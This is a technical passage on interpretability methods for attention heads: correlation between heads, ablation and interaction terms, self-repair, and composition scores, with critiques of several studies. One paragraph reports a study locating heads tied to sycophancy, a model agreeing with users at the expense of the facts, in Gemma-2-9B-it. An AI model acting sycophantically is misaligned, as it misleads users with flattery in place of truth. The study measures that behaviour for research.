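A correlation that remains after fixing the sign could come from a connection between the heads or from another feature the researcher has not yet fixed. Suppose a quarter of the inputs are noisy. Both heads are right 60% of the time on those and always right on the rest, which again gives 90% overall. With the sign fixed, they now correlate at 0.33, and this falls to zero only when whether the input is noisy is also fixed. In a synthetic task, the researcher may be able to list all such features. In ordinary text, listing them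 all is infeasible, so a remaining correlation is weak evidence of a connection.

### A connection can leave no correlation

The reverse case is worse for anyone who hopes to use the matrix to rule connections out. Let $u$ and $v$ be two independent signs, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. An earlier head writes $u$. Two other positions hold $v$ and $-v$, and a later head uses $u$ in its query to choose between them. It reads $v$ when $u = 1$ and $-v$ when $u = -1$, so its output is $uv$. The correlation between the two heads is the average of their product:

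$$E[u \cdot uv] = E[u^2 v] = E[v] = 0.$$

The later head depends on the earlier one on every input. But for either value of the earlier head's output $u$, the later head's output $uv$ is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so no measure that compares only these two outputs can detect the connection.

Holding $v$ fixed reveals the dependence between the two heads' outputs. When $v = 1$ the outputs are identical and correlate at 1, and when $v = -1$ they correlate at −1. Averaging these two correlations gives zero again, so the groups have to stay separate. Regressing out $v$ would also fail to reveal the dependence, because the later head's output has no linear relationship with $v$.

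The correlation between the heads depends on the set of inputs as well as on the heads themselves. If $v$ is 1 on 70% of inputs, its average is 0.4, and the correlation rises from zero to 0.4. Balancing the inputs is usually good practice, but it can hide this kind of dependence.

### Heads that count

The 16-head counting model described earlier is a useful case because its single layer rules out any connection between heads. It has no feed-forward layer and no information about position, and each head works with two dimensions. Zsámboki and colleagues call its task Count01. The input is a string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by "=", and the model must write 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, then end the sequence. The 2s are noise. The 7,000 training strings contained up to 100 of each symbol. In the 1,500 test strings, the 0s and 1s each numbered between 151 and 200, so the model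 had to handle larger counts than it had seen.

Zsámboki and colleagues measured single heads and groups of heads in three ways:

- *Learned accuracy* is the model's accuracy with the outputs of all other heads set to zero. It uses the output layer as trained, including any bias towards one answer.
- *ROC AUC* is the chance that a logit ranks a random input where its token is right above one where it is wrong. They computed it for both answer tokens and kept the higher value. A constant bias does not affect it.
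- *Separation accuracy* is the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the heads' outputs. It shows what information is present, whether or not the model uses it.

The earlier finding that about half of the heads succeeded and about 40% failed used separation accuracy. Groups of just three or four heads had close to perfect separation accuracy, and their ROC AUC was nearly as high. Learned accuracy became high only when most of the heads were present.

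The finding that almost every pair of heads is useless by itself may vary between runs. The matrices of learned accuracy for three random starts are labeled "16 lines", and their values are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from only 16 test strings. In one of these runs, two pairs got all 16 right.

Attention explains why some heads succeed. For a given head, the ratio between its attention to a 0 and its attention to a 1 is the same in every string. Call this ratio $\rho$. If the head ignores the 2s and everything else, and the string has $n_0$ 0s and $n_1$ 1s, its output lies on the line between the value vectors of the two symbols. The share that comes from the 0s is

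$$\frac{\rho n_0}{\rho n_0 + n_1}.$$

When the counts are equal, this share is $\rho/(\rho+1)$ for any string length, so one threshold separates the two answers. The successful heads had $\rho$ near 1 and gave a 0 more than ten times as much attention as a 2. One failed head had a $\rho$ of about 4,900, which put nearly all its outputs at a single point. Another gave 2s about twice as much attention as 0s, so the noise changed its output.

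Zsámboki and colleagues then changed only the attention weights. With attention to the 2s set to zero, all heads separated the answers almost perfectly as long as $\rho$ was between 0.1 and 10, and performance dropped sharply outside that range. With $\rho$ set to 1, performance improved as attention to the 2s fell. This is much stronger evidence than the attention patterns alone, because the intervention made heads that had failed work.

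If one head counted 0s and another counted 1s, a classifier should do much better with both outputs than with either alone. Zsámboki and colleagues found few such pairs and concluded that the heads form a pseudo-ensemble for counting. Some failed heads were exceptions. In one model, heads 2 and 4 had separation accuracies of 53% and 49%, but a classifier given both outputs reached 86%. As with $u$ and $v$, testing each head alone would miss information that is available only from the two together. Pairing two successful heads usually left accuracy at 98% or 99%, which suggests that they fail on many of the same strings.

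A further, less convincing piece of evidence comes from Zsámboki and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.72 between the model's accuracy and the average of its heads' separation accuracies, weighted by how strongly the output layer used each head. They take this as a sign that the model works as a proper ensemble. But the data points are checkpoints from the 10th to the 100th round of training, and both quantities probably improve during training. This shared cause could produce much of the correlation, just as the shared sign did for the two heads.

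The heads also don't need one another to learn. With a two-dimensional embedding and one-dimensional heads, 1.7% of heads trained alone became perfect separators, compared with 0.2% of heads trained in groups of 64. Before training, 1.3% of random heads were already perfect. High separation accuracy in a few heads therefore doesn't prove that they were trained, so an untrained model is a useful control.

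Zsámboki and colleagues do find cooperation between heads in the second part of the task, ending the sequence. In five training runs, 46% of single heads could predict the end with perfect learned accuracy, so the difficulty is in doing both subtasks with one output layer. A head's scores for 4, 5 and the end token keep roughly the same order throughout, and their relative sizes shift towards the end token only after the answer. The model therefore has to combine heads with different biases so that the right token gets the highest score at each position. This cooperation happens in the final sum, without any head using another's output.

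The counting study can distinguish repeated votes from a division of labour, but it cannot test for a pipeline because its model has only one layer. It is more useful as a control for the correlation method, since heads in the same layer cannot communicate with each other. Two of its heads that are each right 98% of the time would correlate at about 0.92 even if their errors were independent, and it would be wrong to read that correlation as communication.

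### Clusters in language models

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether clusters of heads that become active together are groups the model actually needs. The experiments used two ordinary language models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its 64 feed-forward networks in every layer. (Clusters can also come from the weights, as in Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, which a later section covers.)

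For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight each head gave to any position. A head counted as active if this value was above its own median, so every head was active on half the texts. Xu then fitted an Ising model, a statistical model of linked on-off variables, by predicting each head's state from the states of all the others. The coupling between two heads measures how strongly their states are associated after accounting for the other heads. Accounting for the other heads does not hold the input fixed, so two heads that respond to a feature no other head fully captures remain coupled even without a connection between them.

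Xu clustered the heads by the strength of these couplings, ignoring their signs. Xu used labels for known types of head to choose the number of clusters, so the procedure was not completely blind. The final step, which Xu calls a closure test, was to set the outputs of one cluster to zero and compare the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of heads of the same size.

All four tests on the ordinary models passed by Xu's criteria, but the evidence varies in strength.

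| Model and text | Cluster | Rise in loss | Rise with random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, artificial repeated patterns | 5 heads, layer 0 | 1.85 | 0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia, artificial repeated patterns | 25 heads, seven layers | 2.69 | 1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo, natural text | 10 heads, layers 0 and 1 | 1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia, natural text | 9 heads, layers 0 to 3 | 0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |

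On the artificial patterns, removing the cluster did only about two standard deviations more damage than removing random heads from the same layers. That standard deviation is uncertain because it comes from five random sets. OLMo also got only 1% of these patterns right before any removal, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The effect looks far stronger in the third test, where accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%, but part of the difference from the random sets may reflect the importance of early layers rather than anything about the cluster. The cluster was in the first two layers, while under Xu's general procedure the random sets came from the whole model.

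In the fourth test, the loss barely rose, but the correct token's logit fell by 3. Xu suggests that later layers partly rebuilt what was missing, and recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure. But shifting all logits by the same amount doesn't change the softmax output, so if one logit falls by 3 and the loss hardly moves, the others must on average have fallen by nearly as much. The drop in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is better evidence that the heads matter.

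The five-head cluster in OLMo is the most relevant to pipelines. Its heads are all in one layer, so they cannot read one another's output. All ten pairs had positive couplings, and the cluster was the most isolated in the study, but this strong co-activation must come from what the heads read in the input, as in the example with the shared sign. Even a perfect closure test would show only that the model depends on the group, not whether its heads work in parallel or in sequence.

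In OLMoE, heads formed clusters that looked real but, on natural text, had almost no overlap with the known types of head. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings, was 0.006. Xu then divided the texts into four groups by which feed-forward networks processed them. In one group the index rose to 0.191, higher than in any of ten random divisions, which averaged 0.085. Pooling texts processed by different networks had hidden this overlap.

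Removing a 22-head cluster from that group nevertheless lowered the loss by 0.65 on texts in the group and by 1.25 on the others, more than with random heads in both cases. Xu concludes that co-activation can suggest a circuit but not confirm one. The OLMoE result supports this well, although it comes from one model and one way of grouping the texts.

During training, a head's attention pattern can also fail to show whether the head is useful. Xu took heads that attend to the first token in the finished OLMo and removed them from an early checkpoint. Their attention to that token was still far below the level used to classify them, yet removing them reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads. In an early Pythia checkpoint, heads that already attended strongly to the previous token could be removed without any loss of accuracy. Using attention patterns to date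 when heads become useful would therefore give too late a date for the OLMo heads and too early a date for the Pythia heads.

### A head that attention measures missed

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found a similar gap while studying sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the facts. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 social situations under four instructions, one neutral and three describing personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They measured 96 heads in six layers in six ways, including how widely each head spread its attention, how much of that attention went to the persona's description, and how large the head's output was.

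None of the six singled out head 7 in layer 30, but removing the head did. Setting its output to zero changed the model's predictions 13 to 23 times as much as replacing it with its average, the highest such ratio in the study. This suggests that the average can largely replace what the head writes, since it did far less damage than zero, though Jain and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign that it can't. The head may write nearly the same vector on every input, which the model needs but which carries little information about the situation. That would also make the head hard to find by correlation, since a constant output correlates with nothing. Removing the head disturbed the warm persona's predictions 2.34 times as much as those of the other two on average, which is better evidence that the head has a specific role.

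Conversely, head 12 in layer 26 shifted its attention more than any other head under all three personas, but removing it barely changed the output. Jain and colleagues conclude that the shift results from the persona and does not cause the behaviour. That is plausible, but removing one head at a time cannot rule out that another head made up for the loss.

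## Removing heads singly and together

Removing one head at a time can hide its importance if another head makes up for the loss. Removing two heads both singly and together can expose this, and can also show whether the heads contribute separately or need each other. The comparison takes four runs of the model: one intact, two with a single head removed, and one with both removed. It yields a single number, which is easy to misread because quite different organisations of the heads can produce the same value.

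### What to put in a head's place

Later layers were trained with every head's output present, so removing a head requires choosing a replacement for its output. *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zero, *mean ablation* with its average over many inputs, and *resampling ablation* with the head's output on another, randomly chosen input.

In the earlier task with answers "4" and "5", suppose both answers are equally common and a head adds 5 to the right answer's lead when the answer is "4", but only 1 when it is "5". Measured as the lead of "4" over "5", the head's contributions are 5 and −1, which average 2.

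| Replacement | Loss when the answer is 4 | Loss when the answer is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Resampling from any input | 0 or 6, average 3 | 0 or 6, average 3 |
| Resampling from inputs with the other answer | 6 | 6 |

This head always pushes towards "4" by 2, and it also pushes towards the right answer by 3. Zero ablation removes both pushes, while mean ablation leaves the constant one in place. Zero ablation therefore makes sense only if the rest of the model can work normally without the constant push. If later layers rely on it, the damage is weak evidence of what the head computes. This is probably true of head 7 in layer 30 of Gemma, which did far more damage when set to zero than when set to its average.

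Mean ablation assumes that later layers can handle the average output, but the average of two clear signals may be a vector that no real input produces. If the averaged inputs all share the right answer, the average also still contains that answer, and a useful head would look useless. Resampling always supplies a real output, but that output carries information about the wrong input and may actively promote a wrong answer. When contributions add linearly, mean ablation and resampling from any input agree on average, but later nonlinear layers can make them disagree.

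Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation*) measured how much the choice of replacement matters in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one, then checked how often a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head. This happened 60% of the time with zero ablation, 69% with resampling and 75% with mean ablation; chance would give 50%. A finding that appears under only one replacement rule therefore needs an explanation.

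When two heads are resampled together, it is usually best to take both outputs from a single other input. Outputs from two different inputs can contradict each other in ways that never occur in normal use, and the damage may come from that contradiction.

### The interaction between two heads

Let $D_A$ be the drop in logit difference from removing head A, and $D_{AB}$ the drop from removing A and B together. The interaction is

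$$I_{AB} = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B = \text{LD}_{-A} + \text{LD}_{-B} - \text{LD} - \text{LD}_{-AB},$$

where $\text{LD}_{-A}$ is the logit difference without A. The three simplest cases, starting from an intact logit difference of 4, are:

| Organisation | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel streams that add 2 each | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Chain in which B turns A's result into the answer | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
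| Head A with a backup B | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |

In the chain, removing the second head does no further damage once the first is gone, so the joint drop is smaller than the sum of the two single drops (subadditive). When one head backs up the other, the damage appears only when both are missing, so the joint drop is larger than that sum (superadditive).

The chain's numbers do not prove that there is a chain. Suppose A and B work in parallel and never read each other's output, but a neuron in a later layer responds only when both have written something. With $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 for a head that is present and 0 for one that is missing, the neuron adds

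$$4 \cdot \max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

to the logit difference. This is 4 with both heads and 0 with either one missing. The drops are again 4, 4 and 4, and the interaction is again −4. No amount of removing these two heads can separate this AND from a chain. Path patching can, because it changes only what B receives from A. If the two heads are in the same layer, a chain is impossible and the AND is the better guess.

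Two heads can also look like a head and its backup when neither responds to the other's removal. If either head alone is enough for the later neuron, the neuron adds $4 \cdot \min(1, a + b)$. Removing A or B alone then causes no drop, while removing both causes a drop of 4. Comparing B's output with and without A distinguishes the two cases, since a true backup changes its output when A is removed and a head feeding an OR does not.

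Pairs can also miss an interaction altogether. If any one of three heads is enough, removing one costs nothing, removing two costs nothing, and removing all three costs 4. Every pair has an interaction of zero. The dependence appears only in the three-way term,

$$I_{ABC} = D_{ABC} - D_{AB} - D_{AC} - D_{BC} + D_A + D_B + D_C = 4.$$

Larger groups have still higher terms, and the number of removals needed to compute them all doubles with every extra head.

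### Interactions between unconnected heads

When measured by accuracy, heads whose contributions simply add can look like backups or like steps in a chain, as the earlier example with three heads showed. The interaction has the same problem. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and removing either of two parallel heads lowers its accuracy from 100% to 50%, the level of guessing. Removing both can't lower accuracy any further, so all three drops are 50 points and the interaction is −50, as in a chain.

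The logit difference has no such floor, but normalisation can still connect the heads. Most models divide the final vector by a measure of its length before computing the logits. Suppose A and B each write 2 in the direction of the right answer, everything else in the vector has length 3 at right angles to that direction, and the model multiplies the normalised result by 5. If $s$ is the total that the two heads write, then

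$$\text{LD} = \frac{5s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 3^2}}.$$

With both heads, $s = 4$ and the logit difference is 4. Without one of them, $s = 2$ and the logit difference is about 2.77, a drop of 1.23. With neither, it is 0, a drop of 4. The interaction is about +1.55, although neither head's output depends on the other's. Removing one head shortens the vector, so the division enlarges the remaining head's output. Reusing the intact run's scale in the other three runs removes this effect.

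### Self-repair

Michel and colleagues reported in 2019 that most heads could be removed from a trained model with little loss of performance, though this could mean that those heads were useless. Kevin Wang and colleagues found clearer evidence that remaining heads can compensate for removed ones when they studied GPT-2 small on the full version of the name-completion task described earlier. Some heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the answer position. When they removed the three main name movers, eight other heads took over much of the copying. McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda showed in 2024 that normalisation accounts for part of it.

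Gong and colleagues measured the interaction in the same circuit, using zero ablation and four sets of 96 prompts. In the intact model, the margin between the right name and the other name was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single drops | Drop when removed together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

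Removing either group alone causes a small drop that is almost additive across its heads. Removing both groups causes a drop nearly twice the sum of the single-head drops, whereas the effect of removing a random set of the same size was approximately additive. Treating each group as one unit gives an interaction of $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = +0.72$. Removing only the three primary heads would suggest that they hardly matter, but their direct effect in the intact model was 2.52, almost the whole margin.

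About half of the recovery came from heads outside the known backup group, although the paper concentrates on the backups. After Gong and colleagues removed the primaries, the direct effect of the eight backups rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. Some of those other heads normally reduce the margin in favor of the right name, and they probably reduce it less when the name movers have written nothing for them to counteract. The model also kept about half of its margin after losing all eleven primaries and backups, so those heads are not the whole mechanism.

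To test whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the primaries and held the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond. As the researchers scaled the primaries down in steps of a quarter, the backups' outputs grew steadily, up to 15% above their normal size.

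Finding unknown backups is harder because they may do nothing measurable in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example in which the output is proportional to

$$q + (1 - q)\,b,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary head is present and $b$ is 1 if the backup is. With $q = 1$, changing $b$ has no effect at all, so the backup looks exactly like an irrelevant head. With $q = 0$, the output depends entirely on $b$.

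Their method therefore removes a suspected primary group $S$ first. It measures the effect of removing each other head $u$ with $S$ missing, and subtracts the effect of removing $u$ with $S$ in place. For drops in logit difference, the result is

$$D_{S \cup \{u\}} - D_S - D_{\{u\}},$$

which is the interaction between $u$ and the group as a whole. It includes the three-way and higher terms that pair tests miss. Gong and colleagues actually compare the size of the change in the whole output distribution, so they don't need to know which answer is right. Scoring 141 heads took 283 runs over the prompts, against 567 for testing every head with every primary separately.

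With this score, a known backup ranked above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removals. Holding the normalisation scale fixed raised the 94% to 98%. The backups kept about 81% of their score, while the other heads' average fell below zero. Normalisation had therefore been adding noise to the ranking and was not what separated the backups from the other heads.

The method is good for finding candidate backup heads, but does not establish which heads are backups. Only four of its top eight heads were among the eight known backups. Across four kinds of head group, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.12 with the amount of repair each head did. The correlation method from the previous section did almost as well on the known backups. It ranked heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the primaries, and reached 93% without removing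 any heads. But removing the heads it chose had an effect much less like that of removing the real backups.

### Interactions in every context

The interaction between two heads can depend on which other heads are present. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, examined this for ten heads from the same GPT-2 circuit. They ran the model with all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of heads kept or replaced by their averages, on each of five sets of 30 prompts. This took about 21 minutes in total on one CPU.

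They call a pair of heads synergistic if the two together add more than the sum of what each adds alone, and redundant if they add less. By this definition, a chain is synergistic. But the drops from removing the two heads of a chain are *subadditive*, so someone who calculates the interaction from removals and reads a positive value as synergy will call the chain redundant. Describing the drops as "superadditive" or "subadditive" avoids this confusion.

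For each of the 45 pairs, the other eight heads can be in $2^8 = 256$ states, which gives 256 interactions. Aghilar and colleagues report the largest subadditive and largest superadditive interactions, so one pair can have both. Noise inflates these extremes, and they may come from a state far from the intact model. The researchers also repeated the analysis with 26 heads. The table gives average sizes for four kinds of pair. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, while induction and duplicate-token heads help detect the repetition.

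| Pair | Ten heads: subadditive | Ten heads: superadditive | 26 heads: subadditive | 26 heads: superadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token with induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |

Only the first row shows the same clear pattern in both analyses. That pattern fits a chain in which induction heads detect the repeated name and S-inhibition heads use the result, though an AND would give the same sign. The strongest superadditive pair among the ten heads was head 5 in layer 5 with head 0 in layer 3, at 0.226. Each seems able to replace the other, perhaps because both signal that a name has occurred before. But when the analysis included more heads, pairs of this kind were about as subadditive as superadditive.

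Two of the paper's statements do not match its numbers. The paper names head 5 in layer 5 and head 3 in layer 7 as the strongest subadditive pair, with a net score of 0.193, but the four pairs of that kind have an average net score of 0.38, so at least one of them must score higher. It also describes heads that share a role as mainly redundant, but in the ten-head analysis both kinds of same-role pair were more subadditive than superadditive.

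The single-head results show that a head's effect depends on the state of the other heads. Restoring head 9 in layer 9, one of the three primary name movers, changed the logit difference by −0.05 when the other nine heads stayed at their averages. Across all states of the other heads, the effect ranged from −0.27 to +0.53. Aghilar and colleagues say that ordinary single-head tests miss heads like this. However, their single-head test starts from a model without the other nine heads, and a name mover can't do much without the S-inhibition heads. The more common test, removing one head from an intact model, could rank the heads differently.

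### Heads in different layers usually interact

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, studies interactions between components in different layers. Let $m(s, t)$ be the model's margin after scaling down the contribution of an earlier component A by a fraction $s$ and that of a later component B by a fraction $t$. The four runs are the corners of a square, and the interaction is an integral over its area:

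$$I_{AB} = -\iint \frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial s\, \partial t}\; ds\, dt, \qquad 0 \le s, t \le 1.$$

The derivative measures how much the effect of weakening one component changes as the other gets weaker. The interaction vanishes only if this derivative averages to exactly zero, which is unlikely in a network with many nonlinear steps.

Khemais concludes that two heads in different layers interact in general, since removing the earlier one changes what the later one reads. This is correct, but the derivative in the formula is also nonzero when a later layer combines two independent outputs, as in the AND. A small interaction between heads in different layers is therefore expected and is very weak evidence of a pipeline. Its size has to be compared with that of other pairs.

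The sign of the interaction is no easier to predict. Khemais looked for a rule based on the two single drops and found none. He argues from the structure of the derivative that no simple rule should exist. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, three of five tested name pairs gave a measurable interaction between a head and a feed-forward layer at different depths. One candidate rule predicted the sign for two of the three. It failed for Sarah and Tom, where both single drops were positive but the interaction was −0.117. Khemais acknowledges that three cases are far too few to test a rule.

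### Training can change how much a removal costs

Self-repair is partly a product of training. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) compared two small models with the same unusual architecture, which keeps the original token embeddings separate from everything the layers add. One model was trained only on its final prediction. The other was also trained to predict the next token from the output of every layer, which should make layers less likely to leave errors that later layers correct. Kerce set pairs of heads in layer 5 to zero and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

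| Task | Test cases | Change with per-layer training | Change with ordinary training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping capital letters | 8 | −11.4 points | −2.1 points | 5.4 |
| Matching pronouns to gender | 16 | −2.0 points | −0.3 points | 6.7 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 50 | +1.15 points | +0.05 points | 23 |

The claim that effects were 5 to 23 times larger rests on very few cases. The 23 is particularly weak because it is the ratio of two average changes, 1.15 and 0.05 points, and neither is clearly different from zero. The changes in the supervised model had a standard deviation of 6.32 points, so with 50 cases the standard error of the 1.15 is about 0.9 points. The difference in spread is more convincing, since the standard deviation in the other model was 0.63 points, a tenth as large.

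Kerce interprets the larger effects as a sign of less compensation, but they could also mean that the chosen heads do more in the supervised model. Removing groups of heads would help distinguish these explanations, since a model with less self-repair should have smaller superadditive interactions. Even if Kerce is right, per-layer training, like Muşat's separate losses, may create the structure that the experiment is meant to detect, in this case refinement.

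### A practical procedure

In a small model, it is best to test every pair and subset of heads. Eight heads form 28 pairs and 256 subsets, which takes minutes. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, enough for hundreds to pass a test by chance, so larger models need a shortlist. Heads with a large single effect or a large direct effect belong on it, as do pairs that correlate strongly after the known features are fixed. A shortlist based only on single removals would miss backup heads, which can be found by removing the most important heads as a group and looking for others whose effect grows. Some pairs from the same layer are also useful, because they show how large an interaction can be when neither head can feed the other. Removing groups also matters for pseudo-ensembles, as in the counting model, where accuracy depended on having most of the heads present.

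Heads need to be selected and tested on separate data. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, studied single neurons in medical language models, but the same problem applies to heads. They selected neurons on one set of questions and tested them on another, using a threshold that about 2.3% of irrelevant neurons would pass. With roughly 500 candidates per model, about 11 irrelevant neurons could pass, which could be as many as 27% of those selected in one model. Without fresh data, the share could be much higher. Their results also show why reports should include both margin and accuracy. In one model, flattening the selected neurons' weights raised the margin on a second benchmark, but replacing the same neurons' activations with their averages lowered accuracy on that benchmark by 3.3 points.

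Random controls should match the tested heads in more than number. A good control for a pair is two heads from the same layers that have similar effects when removed singly. Gong and colleagues used especially strict controls for their three primary heads. From 5,000 random triples, they kept the 16 that best matched the primaries in damage, size of the change to the output, and depth. When they removed these triples instead, known backups ranked above other heads only 40% of the time. The size of the disturbance alone therefore does not explain the result with the real primaries.

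All four runs should use the same prompts, replacement outputs and normalisation settings, so that shared noise cancels in the interaction. Aghilar and colleagues prove that sharing helps exactly when the covariances between runs that differ by one head add up to more than those between runs that differ by two. This condition held for all 45 of their head pairs, but it failed in a small network trained on XOR, where sharing made the estimate slightly noisier.

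The experimenter should then calculate the interaction for each prompt before averaging, because an average near zero can hide a positive interaction on half the prompts and a negative one on the rest. If the per-prompt interactions have a standard deviation of 1.5, 96 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.30, and narrowing it to ±0.10 takes about 860 prompts. For small samples or skewed values, resampling the prompts with replacement gives a more reliable interval.

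Such an interval describes one trained model. A claim about an architecture needs an interval calculated across training runs instead of prompts, with heads matched by role, for example by what they attend to and what they write. If the effects of removing two heads in different layers remain strongly subadditive when measured as logit differences with the normalisation scale fixed, researchers can then try cutting the connection between those heads.

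## Finding and cutting the connections between heads

To find out whether one head feeds another, researchers examine the weights to see which connections are possible, and use an intervention called path patching to see which of those connections affect the model's answer.

### Three kinds of composition

Call the earlier head A and the later head B. A head's query and key matrices always act together, and so do its value and output matrices, so it is convenient to multiply each pair out:

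$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

Before the softmax, and apart from a constant factor, B's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. Each vector is the sum of A's output $a$ and everything else, $r$. As Wang shows, the score then splits exactly into four terms:

$$r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j \;+\; a_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j \;+\; r_i^\top W_{QK}\, a_j \;+\; a_i^\top W_{QK}\, a_j.$$

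The first term doesn't involve A. The second is *query composition*, in which A's output at position $i$ changes what B matches against. The third is *key composition*, in which A's output at position $j$ changes how well that position matches. The fourth needs A's output on both the query and key sides. *Value composition* adds $W_{OV}\, a_j$ to the content B moves when it attends to position $j$, without changing the attention scores.

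The second head in Adhikari's two-layer name model, for example, depends on query composition. In value composition, if A and B both attend to the previous token, B also receives content from two tokens back, which A had moved one token forward. Elhage and colleagues call such a combination a virtual attention head because the product of the two attention patterns and the product of the two $W_{OV}$ matrices together behave like one head.

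They also found a way to cut all value composition in an attention-only model at once. They ran the model normally and saved its attention patterns. In a second run they fixed those patterns, kept every head's output out of the residual stream, and saved what each head would have written from the embeddings alone. In a third run they added these saved outputs to the residual stream. Any difference in loss between the third run and the normal one must come from value composition. The difference was small in their two-layer model. This test doesn't measure the effects of composition through queries and keys, because the saved attention patterns already included them.

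### The induction circuit

The standard example of a two-layer pipeline relies on key composition. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model can predict "sat" because that word followed "cat" earlier. Treating each word as one token, the circuit works as follows:

1. At the position of "sat", a *previous-token head* attends one position back and copies information about "cat". The position now holds its own token and a record of the token before it.
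2. At the final "cat", an *induction head* in a later layer forms a query for "cat".
3. The induction head's key at "sat" comes from the copied record, so it matches the query, and the head attends there.
4. The induction head's value comes from the token "sat" itself, and its output raises the logit of "sat".

The previous-token head may have no direct effect on the answer, but without it the induction head can't find the right position. The induction head's queries and values need nothing from earlier heads in this minimal version. (A later section covers deduction heads, which are involved in multi-step lookup.)

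Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour, not their connections. They show the model a sequence of random tokens twice and look for heads that, on the second pass, raise the probability of the token that came next on the first. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot pass by knowing which words usually go together. But a head can pass without receiving input from a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues note that models that put position embeddings in the residual stream can use a second algorithm. Passing the test is therefore a reason to look for a pipeline, but does not establish that one exists.

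### Composition scores

If A writes in directions that B doesn't read, the two cannot compose directly. The composition score measures the overlap between these directions:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $W$ is A's write matrix, $W_{OV}$. $R$ is B's read matrix, which is $W_{QK}$ for key composition, its transpose $W_{QK}^\top$ for query composition, and B's own $W_{OV}$ for value composition. The score lies between 0 and 1.

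Wang proves that its square is a weighted average:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the share of A's squared output weight in its $\ell$-th output direction, $p_k$ is the share of B's squared input weight in its $k$-th input direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two directions. The chance level follows easily. If one side is rotated at random in a residual stream of $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine between any two directions averages $1/d$, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to one and no coordinate is special. A weighted average of such terms has the same mean, so

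$$E[C^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

whatever the sizes of the weights. For GPT-2 small, $d = 768$, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

A score well below 1 can still mean perfect overlap. Suppose A writes equally in 64 directions and B reads equally from only those 64. Then $C^2 = 1/64$ and $C = 0.125$, even though everything A writes reaches B. If both heads used all 768 dimensions equally, B would still read everything A writes, but the score would be exactly at chance. The score therefore detects selective overlap and doesn't measure how much information passes.

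The calculation is also easy to get wrong. Elhage and colleagues introduced the score, but a bug in their code reordered the matrices before taking the norm, which can change its value. The corrected diagram of their two-layer model showed more composition than the original, and two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one.

### A map of every connection

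Wang calculated composition scores for every pair of components, including heads, single neurons and the embedding matrices, in seven language models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. Factoring the matrices shortened the calculation to 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card. Wang then used an exact formula for the variance of $C^2$ under random rotation to measure how many standard deviations each pair's $C^2$ is from chance.

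Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70–89% of the head pairs in each model were more than two standard deviations from chance. Some overlapped more than random directions would, and others less. Wang calls the second group avoidant. In GPT-2 small the balance depended on the kind of composition:

| Composition | Pairs above chance | Pairs below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 61% | 27% |
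| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

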